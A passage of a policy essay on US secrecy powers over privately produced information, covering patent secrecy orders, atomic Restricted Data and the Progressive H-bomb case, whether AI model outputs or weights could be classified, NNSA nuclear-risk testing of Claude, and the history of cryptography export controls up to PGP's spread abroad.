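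Published patents did not list citations until February 1947, so Gross repeated the test with new words in patent titles. Words that were first used in outsiders' secret patents from 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than words from open patents. The reverse was true for words from 1943 and 1944.

The effect of patent secrecy on American invention as a whole is unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before the war and kept growing after it, apart from a dip in 1946–48 that may simply reflect the end of military research.

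### Whether the secrets stayed secret

Gross also tested for leakage by tracking the spread of new words. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and measured how often they appeared between 1935 and 1955 in the full text of other patents and in Google's scanned books.

Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. From 1945 they became much more common and remained so. In books, the average word from an open patent gained about 0.06 uses per million words of text after the war, and the average word from a secret patent gained about 0.4 more than that. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump in books. People most wanted to write about the secret inventions, so the earlier absence of these inventions from print suggests that wartime controls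 were working.

This test measures public mention. A spy who copies a blueprint does not publish it in a book, and a foreign military that obtains an invention has good reason to keep it secret. The results are therefore compatible with extensive espionage or with none.

This evidence also cannot separate the effect of secrecy orders from that of other controls of the time, because the government classified much of its own research, including work in the same fields. The jump begins in 1945, the year the war ended, although the general lifting of orders took effect only on November 30. Officials had lifted more than a thousand orders before then, mostly in 1945, but the end of wartime secrecy in general could have produced much of the pattern.

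Words are also a poor proxy for inventions. Gross's examples include "radar", "fission" and "penicillin", but Alexander Fleming had already named penicillin in print in 1929. A secrecy order could at most hide later work on the drug, such as a better way to make it. The safest reading is that the wartime controls together kept a good deal of technical detail out of print, but that the share due to secrecy orders is unknown.

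### Orders under the 1951 Act

A world war is an unusual setting, with the government directing much of the country's research. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied the peacetime system. They found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been under secrecy orders, and excluded 421 with foreign owners.

Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so the researchers counted citations to the older patents that the secret inventions built on. Suppose two antenna patents from the same year have each received three citations by 1986. That year, one inventor builds on the first antenna and receives a secrecy order, while another builds on the second and publishes as usual. If publication encourages further work, the second antenna should receive more citations from then on.

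To find such pairs, de Rassenfosse and colleagues first matched each secret patent with open ones of the same technical class and filing year, limited to examiners who had handled at least one secret application. They then matched the older patents by class, year, American or foreign ownership, and the exact number of citations received before the order. The main analysis covers orders that lasted at least three years, since the patent office at that time published nothing until it granted a patent, typically after about 23 months, and a shorter order might not have delayed publication much. This left 505 older patents linked to secret inventions and 1,244 linked to open ones.

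While the orders were in force, patents linked to secret inventions received on average 1.35 fewer citations each than patents linked to open inventions, which the researchers report as a 41 percent drop. By five years after the secret inventions were published, the gap had grown to 2.48 citations, or 45 percent. These percentages use the average of both groups as the baseline. With only the open group as the baseline, which is arguably more natural, the drops are about 36 and 40 percent. A statistical model designed for count data gives 29 and 33 percent. The loss is substantial on any of these figures, but the headline estimate is near the top of the range.

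Several checks suggest that secrecy caused the drop. Secrecy orders lasting less than a year, which should not have delayed publication, had no detectable effect. When the researchers counted later patents with similar text instead of citations, they again found fewer for the secret group.

Citations from organizations other than defense contractors fell by more than those from contractors, though these organizations had less reason to expect a secrecy order. This suggests that the drop was not mainly due to defense companies continuing to invent but no longer filing patents in sensitive fields. If it were, most of the drop should have come from defense contractors, who knew most about secrecy orders.

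The loss of citations also varied with distance. The researchers found no clear loss within 500 kilometers of the older patent's owner, but a large loss farther away. People in the same region may share contacts or work on similar problems, and so depend less on published documents. The researchers do not take the finding for nearby inventors as a sign that people were breaking their secrecy orders.

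The sample contains only inventions whose secrecy had ended. Inventions still under secrecy orders may be more dangerous, and the study cannot show what harm their continued secrecy does. Unlike a random draw, matching also cannot rule out every difference between the groups.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that secrecy reduces later invention, and that the loss extends beyond the companies that receive the orders. Gross's figure of 1.77 means that patents with long secrecy received about 43 percent fewer citations than patents with short secrecy, after the same allowance for differences between years. This is close to the 41 percent in the later study, but the match is partly luck because the studies measured different things. Gross counted citations to the secret patents themselves and compared long secrecy with short, whereas de Rassenfosse and colleagues counted citations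 to the secret patents' predecessors and compared secrecy with publication.

The studies differ more on what happens after an order ends. Both refer to a lost generation of inventions, but in the wartime data the gap fades within a few years. In the later data, the older patents lost almost as many citations in the five years after publication as they had during secrecy. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that the wartime secrets came out together as thousands of engineers were returning to civilian work, while the later ones came out one at a time and attracted less notice.

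De Rassenfosse and colleagues take the drop in follow-on work as a sign that the Invention Secrecy Act makes sensitive inventions less visible, as intended. That is reasonable for American readers, but the researchers excluded foreign citations from their counts, and Gross did not examine foreign inventors separately. There is therefore fairly good evidence that secrecy orders slowed American inventors, but mostly indirect evidence that they slowed the foreign rivals they were aimed at.

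## Atomic secrecy and the classification of privately produced information

Unlike a secrecy order, classification does not depend on a patent application, but outside the nuclear field it seldom reaches private work.

### What officials can ordinarily classify

Officials classify most secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order keeps the four conditions of its predecessor, *Executive Order 12958*. An official with classification authority must make the decision, the information must fall into a listed category, and the official must conclude that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The fourth condition, which matters most for AI companies, is that the government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it.

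A model that a company builds with its own money does not meet this condition, so the president has no power under the order to classify its weights, however dangerous the president considers them.

A government contract allows officials to classify information a company produces, but only from the work the contract covers. If the Defense Department pays a company to build a model, the weights are information produced for the government, and officials can classify them. If the department instead takes a commercial model and trains a copy of it on secret documents, officials can classify the copy but have no evident authority to classify the original. If the government only tests a model, officials can classify their questions and conclusions, and company staff with clearances must then keep these secret, but the company can go on selling the model. A testing agreement could give an agency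 the right to delay the release, but the company would have to consent.

### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear secrecy began without any law. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that physicists in the United States began withholding papers on uranium fission in early 1940, after Leo Szilard had urged it for a year. An admiral told them to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This is one of the better historical cases for withholding research, but the secrecy depended on a small field in which most people feared the same enemy.

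After the war, Congress wanted firmer control of atomic information. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators could not find a workable line between the two, and news of Soviet spying broke during the debate. The final Act controlled nearly all of both. Its replacement, the 1954 Act, made declassification easier but kept the central category, Restricted Data. Restricted Data covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes whatever officials have declassified or moved to another category.

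In Quist's reading, Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any decision by an official. A person without a clearance could therefore write down an original idea and have no right to keep the piece of paper.

The penalties are much heavier than those for breaking a patent secrecy order. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who discloses such data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Anyone who discloses it with only "reason to believe" that it will be used in this way faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. These penalties apply even if the person obtained the data lawfully. The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to break it.

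The Energy Department's rules are milder than the phrase "born classified" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the department presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is Restricted Data until its classification director has reviewed it. The director must consider whether the information is already widely known and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide whether to classify information that a private person generated without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not give details. Quist doubts that the Act allows officials this much discretion, so it is unclear whether privately generated information is already classified before that decision.

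The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, set these rules to expire in five years unless the department extends them. The change was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless it drew significant objections. If the rules lapsed, the Act and its penalties would remain, but private inventors would lose the protection of having a decision made at the top of the department.

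The government has seldom had to compel private parties to keep atomic information secret. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program, objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request. The Department of Energy did not formally classify private information under its rules until 2001, when it classified a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

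### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, refused to comply. Its editors considered nuclear secrecy oppressive and ineffective, and they commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had a degree in economics, a few college science courses and no security clearance. He pieced the design together over about six months by reading, touring weapons plants, and interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees.

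The case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee. According to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine itself sent the article to the Energy Department on February 27 and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8. Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day and heard full arguments on March 26.

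The magazine argued that all its information was already public. Warren disagreed, partly because the physicist Hans Bethe, whose own article *Scientific American* had cut in 1950, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design. Warren also thought that an author adds something by assembling scattered facts, because he has to recognize which facts matter and guess correctly what is missing. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

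Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he worried that the article would save time for a medium-sized country with a weapons program by helping it avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American explosion. He found that the editors had reason to believe publication would injure the United States, and that "communicates" in the Act includes printing in a magazine. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War, partly because a specific statute forbade this disclosure.

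Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, a later court could correct the mistake, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. The weakness of this argument is that it can justify almost any restraint if the feared harm is large enough, and Warren had no estimate of how likely the harm was. He also relied on written statements, so neither side could cross-examine the other's experts.

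Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction and first offered both sides a panel of mediators. The magazine's lawyer replied that its editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights, as Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported. The injunction covered only the technical passages, but the magazine held back the article.

The secret came out anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report in the library of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and Warren ruled in June that the mistake did not make the report public. Government scientists complained that the government's court papers had confirmed Morland's design was substantially correct. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, described his own design in a letter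 to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped the case.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) consists of the word "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent, but a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. The Justice Department announced in 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone over the disclosures, so the case did not test the criminal provisions either.

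The lawsuit delayed publication by about six months, but it also made an obscure magazine's article famous and helped confirm that the article was right. The Energy Department's current rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on suspected secrets in published work, because a comment can do more damage than the publication. It is hard for the government to conduct a public lawsuit without making such a comment.

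### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers

If an AI model combined public facts into a workable weapon design, its answer would be much like Morland's article. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that such an answer could be Restricted Data, and that a court would very likely hold the model liable for communicating it.

That conclusion seems too strong, and it leaves open who would be liable. The Act punishes people and organizations, and a model is neither. With hosted access, the obvious defendant is the developer, whose servers send the answer. A user who passes the answer on also communicates it, and a user who obtained it to harm the United States commits a separate crime.

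To convict a developer, prosecutors would have to prove at least that it had reason to believe someone would use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren largely assumed this once he had found the information dangerous. They add that developers have publicly warned of nuclear risks from their own models. But the editors of *The Progressive* knew which article was at issue, and officials had told them in person that it contained secrets. A developer knows only that some unknown prompt might produce a dangerous answer, and it may have installed filters to prevent this. The government could strengthen its case considerably by showing the developer a specific dangerous answer and warning it, as officials warned the magazine.

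It is harder to say whether the weights themselves could be Restricted Data. The Act lists a "model" among the things that can incorporate such data, but the word plainly means a physical object, since it appears between "plan" and "instrument" in a list from the 1950s. The Energy Department's definition of classified matter is more useful because it includes anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights could qualify if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If the developer can block the dangerous answers, perhaps only those answers would be classified. On this reading, the Act is more likely to restrict open-weight release than hosted access, whereas export law generally exempts published software.

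It should also matter how the model arrives at its answer. If a leaked design was in the training data and the model can reproduce it, the weights contain the design roughly as a compressed file would. If the model has instead learned enough physics to work out a design over many steps, its weights are more like a trained physicist than a document, and the Act does not treat physicists themselves as secret. Warren's example of Taylor fits this distinction because the photograph revealed the power of the explosion only to someone who could do the calculation.

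If the government declared the weights of a commercial model to be Restricted Data, engineers without clearances could no longer work with them, and the developer could not lawfully send a copy to an ordinary cloud provider. Even a vague public notice might reveal to foreign intelligence services which model to steal. The government therefore has good reasons to settle such cases privately.

### Testing models for nuclear risk

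A developer cannot easily check its own model for nuclear secrets, because it does not know what they are and the people who do are not allowed to tell it. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* gives this as the reason the company works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the agency began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). An Anthropic official told WIRED that the agency did this on a top secret system and has since tested successive Claude models, in an article Briefly reposted as *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

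In 2025 the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and potentially dangerous ones. The NNSA supplied example prompts without sharing its classified information, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous queries and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent, which implies that nearly three quarters of the test cases were dangerous. With so few harmless questions, the test is weak evidence of how often the classifier would wrongly flag a physics student among millions of real users. By August 2025 Anthropic was running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

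Anthropic changed its product without a court order, and the NNSA did not have to reveal what it was protecting. This kind of cooperation depends on a willing developer with good government contacts. Zhang and Henderson doubt that private conversations will be enough once smaller developers build similarly capable models, and they want the government to publish thresholds and a clear testing procedure. They also question whether restricting information is still the right approach. The WIRED article notes that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. If that is right, controls on plutonium and enriched uranium probably matter more than controls on a model's output.

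### Cyber and biological capabilities

The Act gives the government no comparable power over the other capabilities that worry it. A method for making a virus more contagious or for breaking into a power grid is not Restricted Data, however dangerous it is. The Federation of American Scientists raised this problem with Warren in 1979, suggesting that genetic engineering might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. Congress has never created a biological or cyber counterpart to Restricted Data. Warren wrote that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute, but he was a single trial judge, and his case concerned the hydrogen bomb.

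For cyber capabilities, the executive branch has to rely on ordinary classification. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. Officials can keep the tests and scores secret, but classification law does not stop the developer of a privately built model from publishing its weights, even if the model does alarmingly well on the tests.

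## How the United States licensed exports of cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the 1970s, private researchers and companies were designing strong encryption without government money or secrets, so officials could not ordinarily classify their work. Officials could still control its export. Until 2000, export law was the government's main way of restricting private cryptography.

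### What the government wanted to protect

The NSA could read fewer foreign messages if foreigners bought good American encryption. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study requested by Congress, gives two purposes for the controls. First, the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, although senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run anyway. Second, it wanted to watch and influence what companies were building. Any company that hoped to export had to describe its product to officials, whose decisions affected what companies designed next.

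According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), almost all buyers of encryption after World War II were military, so officials put all of it on the Munitions List. The State Department runs this list under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An item belongs on the list if it is "inherently military in character", whoever the customer is.

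That description became less accurate as banks and other businesses began to use encryption. Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, but encryption strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a military secret.

### Applying for a license in the early 1990s

A company that wanted to sell a program with built-in encryption abroad first had to find out whether the State Department or the Commerce Department controlled its export. It could ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, which the department made relying heavily on the NSA's advice. The ruling mattered a good deal, as the National Research Council's comparison of the two departments' control lists shows.

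| | Munitions List (State Department) | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Similar foreign products | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Approval | Usually a separate license for each customer | Usually one review of the product |

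When the State Department released a program to the Commerce Department, it usually released only the compiled version, which is hard to modify. The source code, which programmers write and edit, generally stayed on the Munitions List.

A program that stayed on the Munitions List normally needed a license naming the product and the customer. This requirement worked better for fighter aircraft than for software, which companies often sold through dealers who did not know the final buyers or did not want to reveal them. In 1994 the State Department began letting companies ship approved products directly to customers in approved countries under a single license.

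The NSA reviewed applications case by case. In written answers to a journalist, published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the agency said it approved over 90 percent of the cryptographic products that the State Department referred to it. The formal review usually took only a few weeks. But the National Research Council explains that companies often negotiated with the NSA and agreed on any changes to the product before applying. The approval rate therefore leaves out companies that gave up before applying and includes products that were weakened to win approval.

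Some applications were delayed even when nobody objected to them. One company wanted to use its own encryption software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts promised a "rubber-stamp" approval, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Officials did not have to explain a refusal, sometimes because the reasons were classified, and no independent body heard appeals.

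The controls were looser for some customers and products. Products meant only for banking could use encryption of any strength, and American companies could usually get licenses to use strong encryption in their foreign subsidiaries. In 1990 the government also moved products that check a user's identity, but do not hide messages, to the Commerce list.

Once people began sharing software over the internet, it became less clear what counted as an export. A 1994 State Department letter apparently let one party post encryption software on an American server if the server blocked foreign users. The party could instead put the software in a folder whose name changed every few minutes, with a public notice giving the current name and limiting use to Americans and Canadians. The letter did not bind the department, even toward the party that received it.

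### The 40-bit limit

Software companies wanted a faster and more predictable way to export programs they sold in large numbers. Their trade association took the problem to the president's national security adviser, who told the NSA to negotiate. Under the resulting 1992 agreement, mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used either of two approved encryption methods, RC2 and RC4, with a key no longer than 40 bits. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without public comment.

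Each bit of a key is either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, used a 56-bit key, which has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. A 128-bit key has 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, times as many as a 40-bit key.

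If an encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one and will, on average, find the right one after trying half of them. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long the same machine would need to try every key, assuming each key takes the same time to test.

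| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years |

With 1,000 such machines, costing about $83 million, an attacker could try every 56-bit key in less than three years. A wealthy government could therefore hope to break DES, especially with purpose-built equipment, but an ordinary criminal could not. No feasible number of machines could have tried every 128-bit key. Encryption with 40-bit keys gave little protection against a determined attacker. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break it in about a month. That estimate seems too short, given that a much more expensive machine needed 15 days to try every key in 1996, but a patient amateur could certainly have broken it.

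Even 40-bit encryption was a nuisance to the NSA. Diffie and Landau note that interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second and cannot spend days breaking each one first, so weak encryption on even a few percent of the world's messages would have seriously hampered collection. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

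### A warning letter and voluntary review

The ITAR also covered "technical data", which included unclassified information that someone could use to design or make anything on the Munitions List. On a broad reading, an American researcher was exporting arms if he or she explained an encryption method at a conference that foreigners attended.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, that publishing and presenting cryptography research could break the law. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

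The letter cited articles by Martin Hellman of Stanford University, whose group was developing public-key cryptography. This method lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which areas of research to avoid, but they would not say. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but added that the university could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented their work while they stood on stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

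The following May, an internal Justice Department memorandum concluded that the ITAR was unconstitutional where it imposed a prior restraint on private researchers' cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, and the NSA was still claiming the power to impose such restraints in 1980, according to Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984).

Inman first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, a proposal that an NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs describes as "dead on arrival". At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education then set up a study group of researchers, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, and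 an author who disagreed could take the matter to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after the committee's review, the author was free to publish. George Davida, whose own secrecy order the government had lifted in 1978, was the only member to dissent, because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

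*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982. The agency found security problems in two of them and resolved both cases to the satisfaction of everyone involved. It was still uneasy, because a "blockbuster" paper could reach a journal's reviewers before the NSA had read it.

Accounts of how authors responded conflict. Pierce considered the system a failure and quoted a 1982 book's claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial number, and MIT routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the system as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Inman later recalled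 that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Nobody seems to have counted the papers that authors chose not to submit, so the small number of objections is weak evidence of how well the system would have caught a dangerous result.

The threat of the ITAR also remained, and in August 1982 federal officials used it to force the removal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego, Pierce notes.

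Officials could also influence publication through research grants. When the National Science Foundation funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman in 1980, it required him to offer any potentially classifiable results for review and to wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same condition for Adleman's collaborator Ronald Rivest, and the foundation agreed to different wording. Wallerstein warns against assuming that such arrangements would work in other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and a government agency that understood their papers.

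### Clipper and key recovery

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. The government worried that such phones would defeat court-approved wiretaps, and in April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The chip used a classified encryption method with an 80-bit key, far stronger than DES. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts, and officials with legal authority could obtain both parts and decrypt the calls.

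The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments opposed it. AT&T put the chip in its phone, but few others wanted it. Foreign buyers in particular had little reason to choose a product that the American government could unlock.

Officials then tried to make key escrow more attractive by linking it to exports. In 1995 they proposed looser export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held copies of the keys. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Encryption designed specifically for military use stayed under the State Department's control. During 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", which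 was largely a new name for key escrow because the old one had a bad reputation by then.

The move to Commerce changed less than the table of the two lists suggests. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreigners could buy a similar product elsewhere, but the order exempted encryption from this rule. The stated reason was that neither the public nor a court could examine the question without exposing classified information. State Department licensing staff moved to Commerce with the work, and the Justice Department joined the process.

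The key-recovery policy did not last its full two years. In September 1998 the administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products without requiring key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that the administration also eased exports of stronger encryption to insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. By then, many customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost little more to use. That December the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to set a 64-bit limit for uncontrolled mass-market products. Members could still apply the agreement as they saw fit.

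### The rules of 2000 and what remains

Vice President Al Gore announced in September 1999 that the government would largely abandon key-length limits, and the new rules appeared on January 14, 2000. A company could export encryption of any strength to almost any non-government customer, except in embargoed countries. It first had to submit the product for a technical review, and could ship it after 30 days. Products that met a definition of "retail" could also go to foreign governments. Powerful network equipment did not qualify as retail, so selling it to most foreign governments still required a license. This requirement protected the NSA's access to national communication systems, which were some of its most important targets.

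In October 2000 the government loosened its export rules further, letting companies ship most encryption to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as the companies had submitted it for review.

The number of license applications fell quickly. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office now called BIS, lists 1,094 applications in fiscal 2000, 37 percent fewer than the year before. Officials denied only nine of them. The bureau's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) lists 341 applications for the following year.

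Technical reviews continued at about 80 requests a month in both years. By fiscal 2004 there were more than 1,520 requests a year, covering 2,500 items, according to the Department of Commerce's *2005 Foreign Policy Controls* (2005). Companies also had to report many sales afterwards. The department's guide for exporters, *Encryption Policy* (2000), told them to send a copy of each review request to an address in Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

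Anyone could publish source code without waiting for a review, as long as they told the government where to find it. Officials could not refuse permission.

Much of this system still applies, with less paperwork. Exporters must classify their encryption products under the Export Administration Regulations. They can classify many products themselves and report them once a year, but more sensitive ones still need a government review, and some require regular sales reports. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses nonstandard cryptography.

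### Why the government retreated

Pressure from industry best explains when the administration loosened the controls. Members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen them since 1996, but never had enough votes to override a promised veto. In 1999 one of these bills passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. It was headed for a vote by the full House when the administration announced new rules that would do much the same. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a permanent loss of power to Congress. Gore was also running for president, and Diffie and Landau note that he needed support in Silicon Valley.

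The availability of foreign encryption products made refusing export licenses less useful, but it does not explain why the government relaxed its controls in 1999, because those products had been on sale for years and the 1996 order expressly allowed officials to disregard them. Foreign competition mattered more in June 2000, when the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners. The Clinton administration announced matching changes within weeks.

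The government also faced Daniel Bernstein's free-speech lawsuit over encryption source code. Losing in the Supreme Court could have endangered the government's power over published software, and the new rules gave it grounds to ask for an end to the case. The lawsuit plausibly explains why the rules treated public source code generously, but it is less likely to explain why companies could suddenly sell strong encryption in ordinary commercial products.

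The security agencies' interests had also changed. Landau (2014) writes in *Under the Radar* that the NSA came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s, as protecting private communications became a national security priority. The Defense Department wanted to save money by buying commercial products, but export controls discouraged companies from giving those products strong encryption. Key recovery had also disappointed the NSA, because it was better suited to police reading one suspect's messages under a court order than to an agency collecting foreign communications in bulk.

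With the 2000 rules, the government mostly stopped trying to delay strong encryption, but officials could still examine new products and track many of their sales. Keeping these powers probably made the change easier for the agencies to accept. It is a weaker explanation of why the change happened, since the old rules let the agencies both examine products and block their export.

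## What leaked past the cryptography controls and what they cost

People outside the United States could get strong encryption long before the government relaxed its export rules in 2000. Some copied American programs, and others bought or wrote their own. Officials could still reasonably argue that the controls delayed the everyday use of encryption. But the delay cost American companies business and left weaknesses in internet software that researchers were still finding in 2015.

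### Pretty Good Privacy

In June 1991 someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, on Usenet, an international network of discussion groups. Copies soon spread abroad. Exporting such a program required a license, and the government spent three years investigating whether its American author, Phil Zimmermann, had illegally exported a munition. Zimmermann faced a possible prison sentence and spent thousands of dollars on his defense, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. He consistently denied putting the program on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

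On January 11, 1996, William Keane, a federal prosecutor in San Jose, California, announced that he was dropping the Zimmermann investigation but would not explain why. He told a newspaper, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export" (quoted in a mailing-list post, McCullagh, 1996, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*). Programmers therefore still did not know whether posting encryption software online was a crime.

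By then people had found a safer way to get the program out of the country. MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, and in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described reconstructing the program by scanning the pages and converting them to text. The book's foreword warned that the book itself might not be exportable because the State Department had not cleared it, but international book distributors seemed to take no notice.

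After the Commerce Department took over export controls on commercial encryption at the end of 1996, its rules exempted source code printed in books but not source code on disks, a distinction the courts were also considering. Zimmermann's company published the source code of PGP 5 in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages. Activists bought the books in the United States, took them to Norway and scanned them. Ståle Schumacher, who ran an international PGP website, expected to have a legal European version ready by the end of the month. The American version had already been exported illegally to a server in the Netherlands, although MIT's download page was set up to block foreign users.

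The legal method also became easier with practice. Volunteers shared the proofreading of the scanned pages for PGP 5.0. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) reports that Schumacher and one colleague did all the work for version 5.5 themselves and finished much faster.

PGP's spread is clear evidence that export controls could not keep a popular program inside the country once Americans could download it freely. It is weaker evidence about how many foreigners encrypted their messages, because PGP was a separate program that people had to find, install and learn to use, and most computer users never did.

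### Counting foreign products

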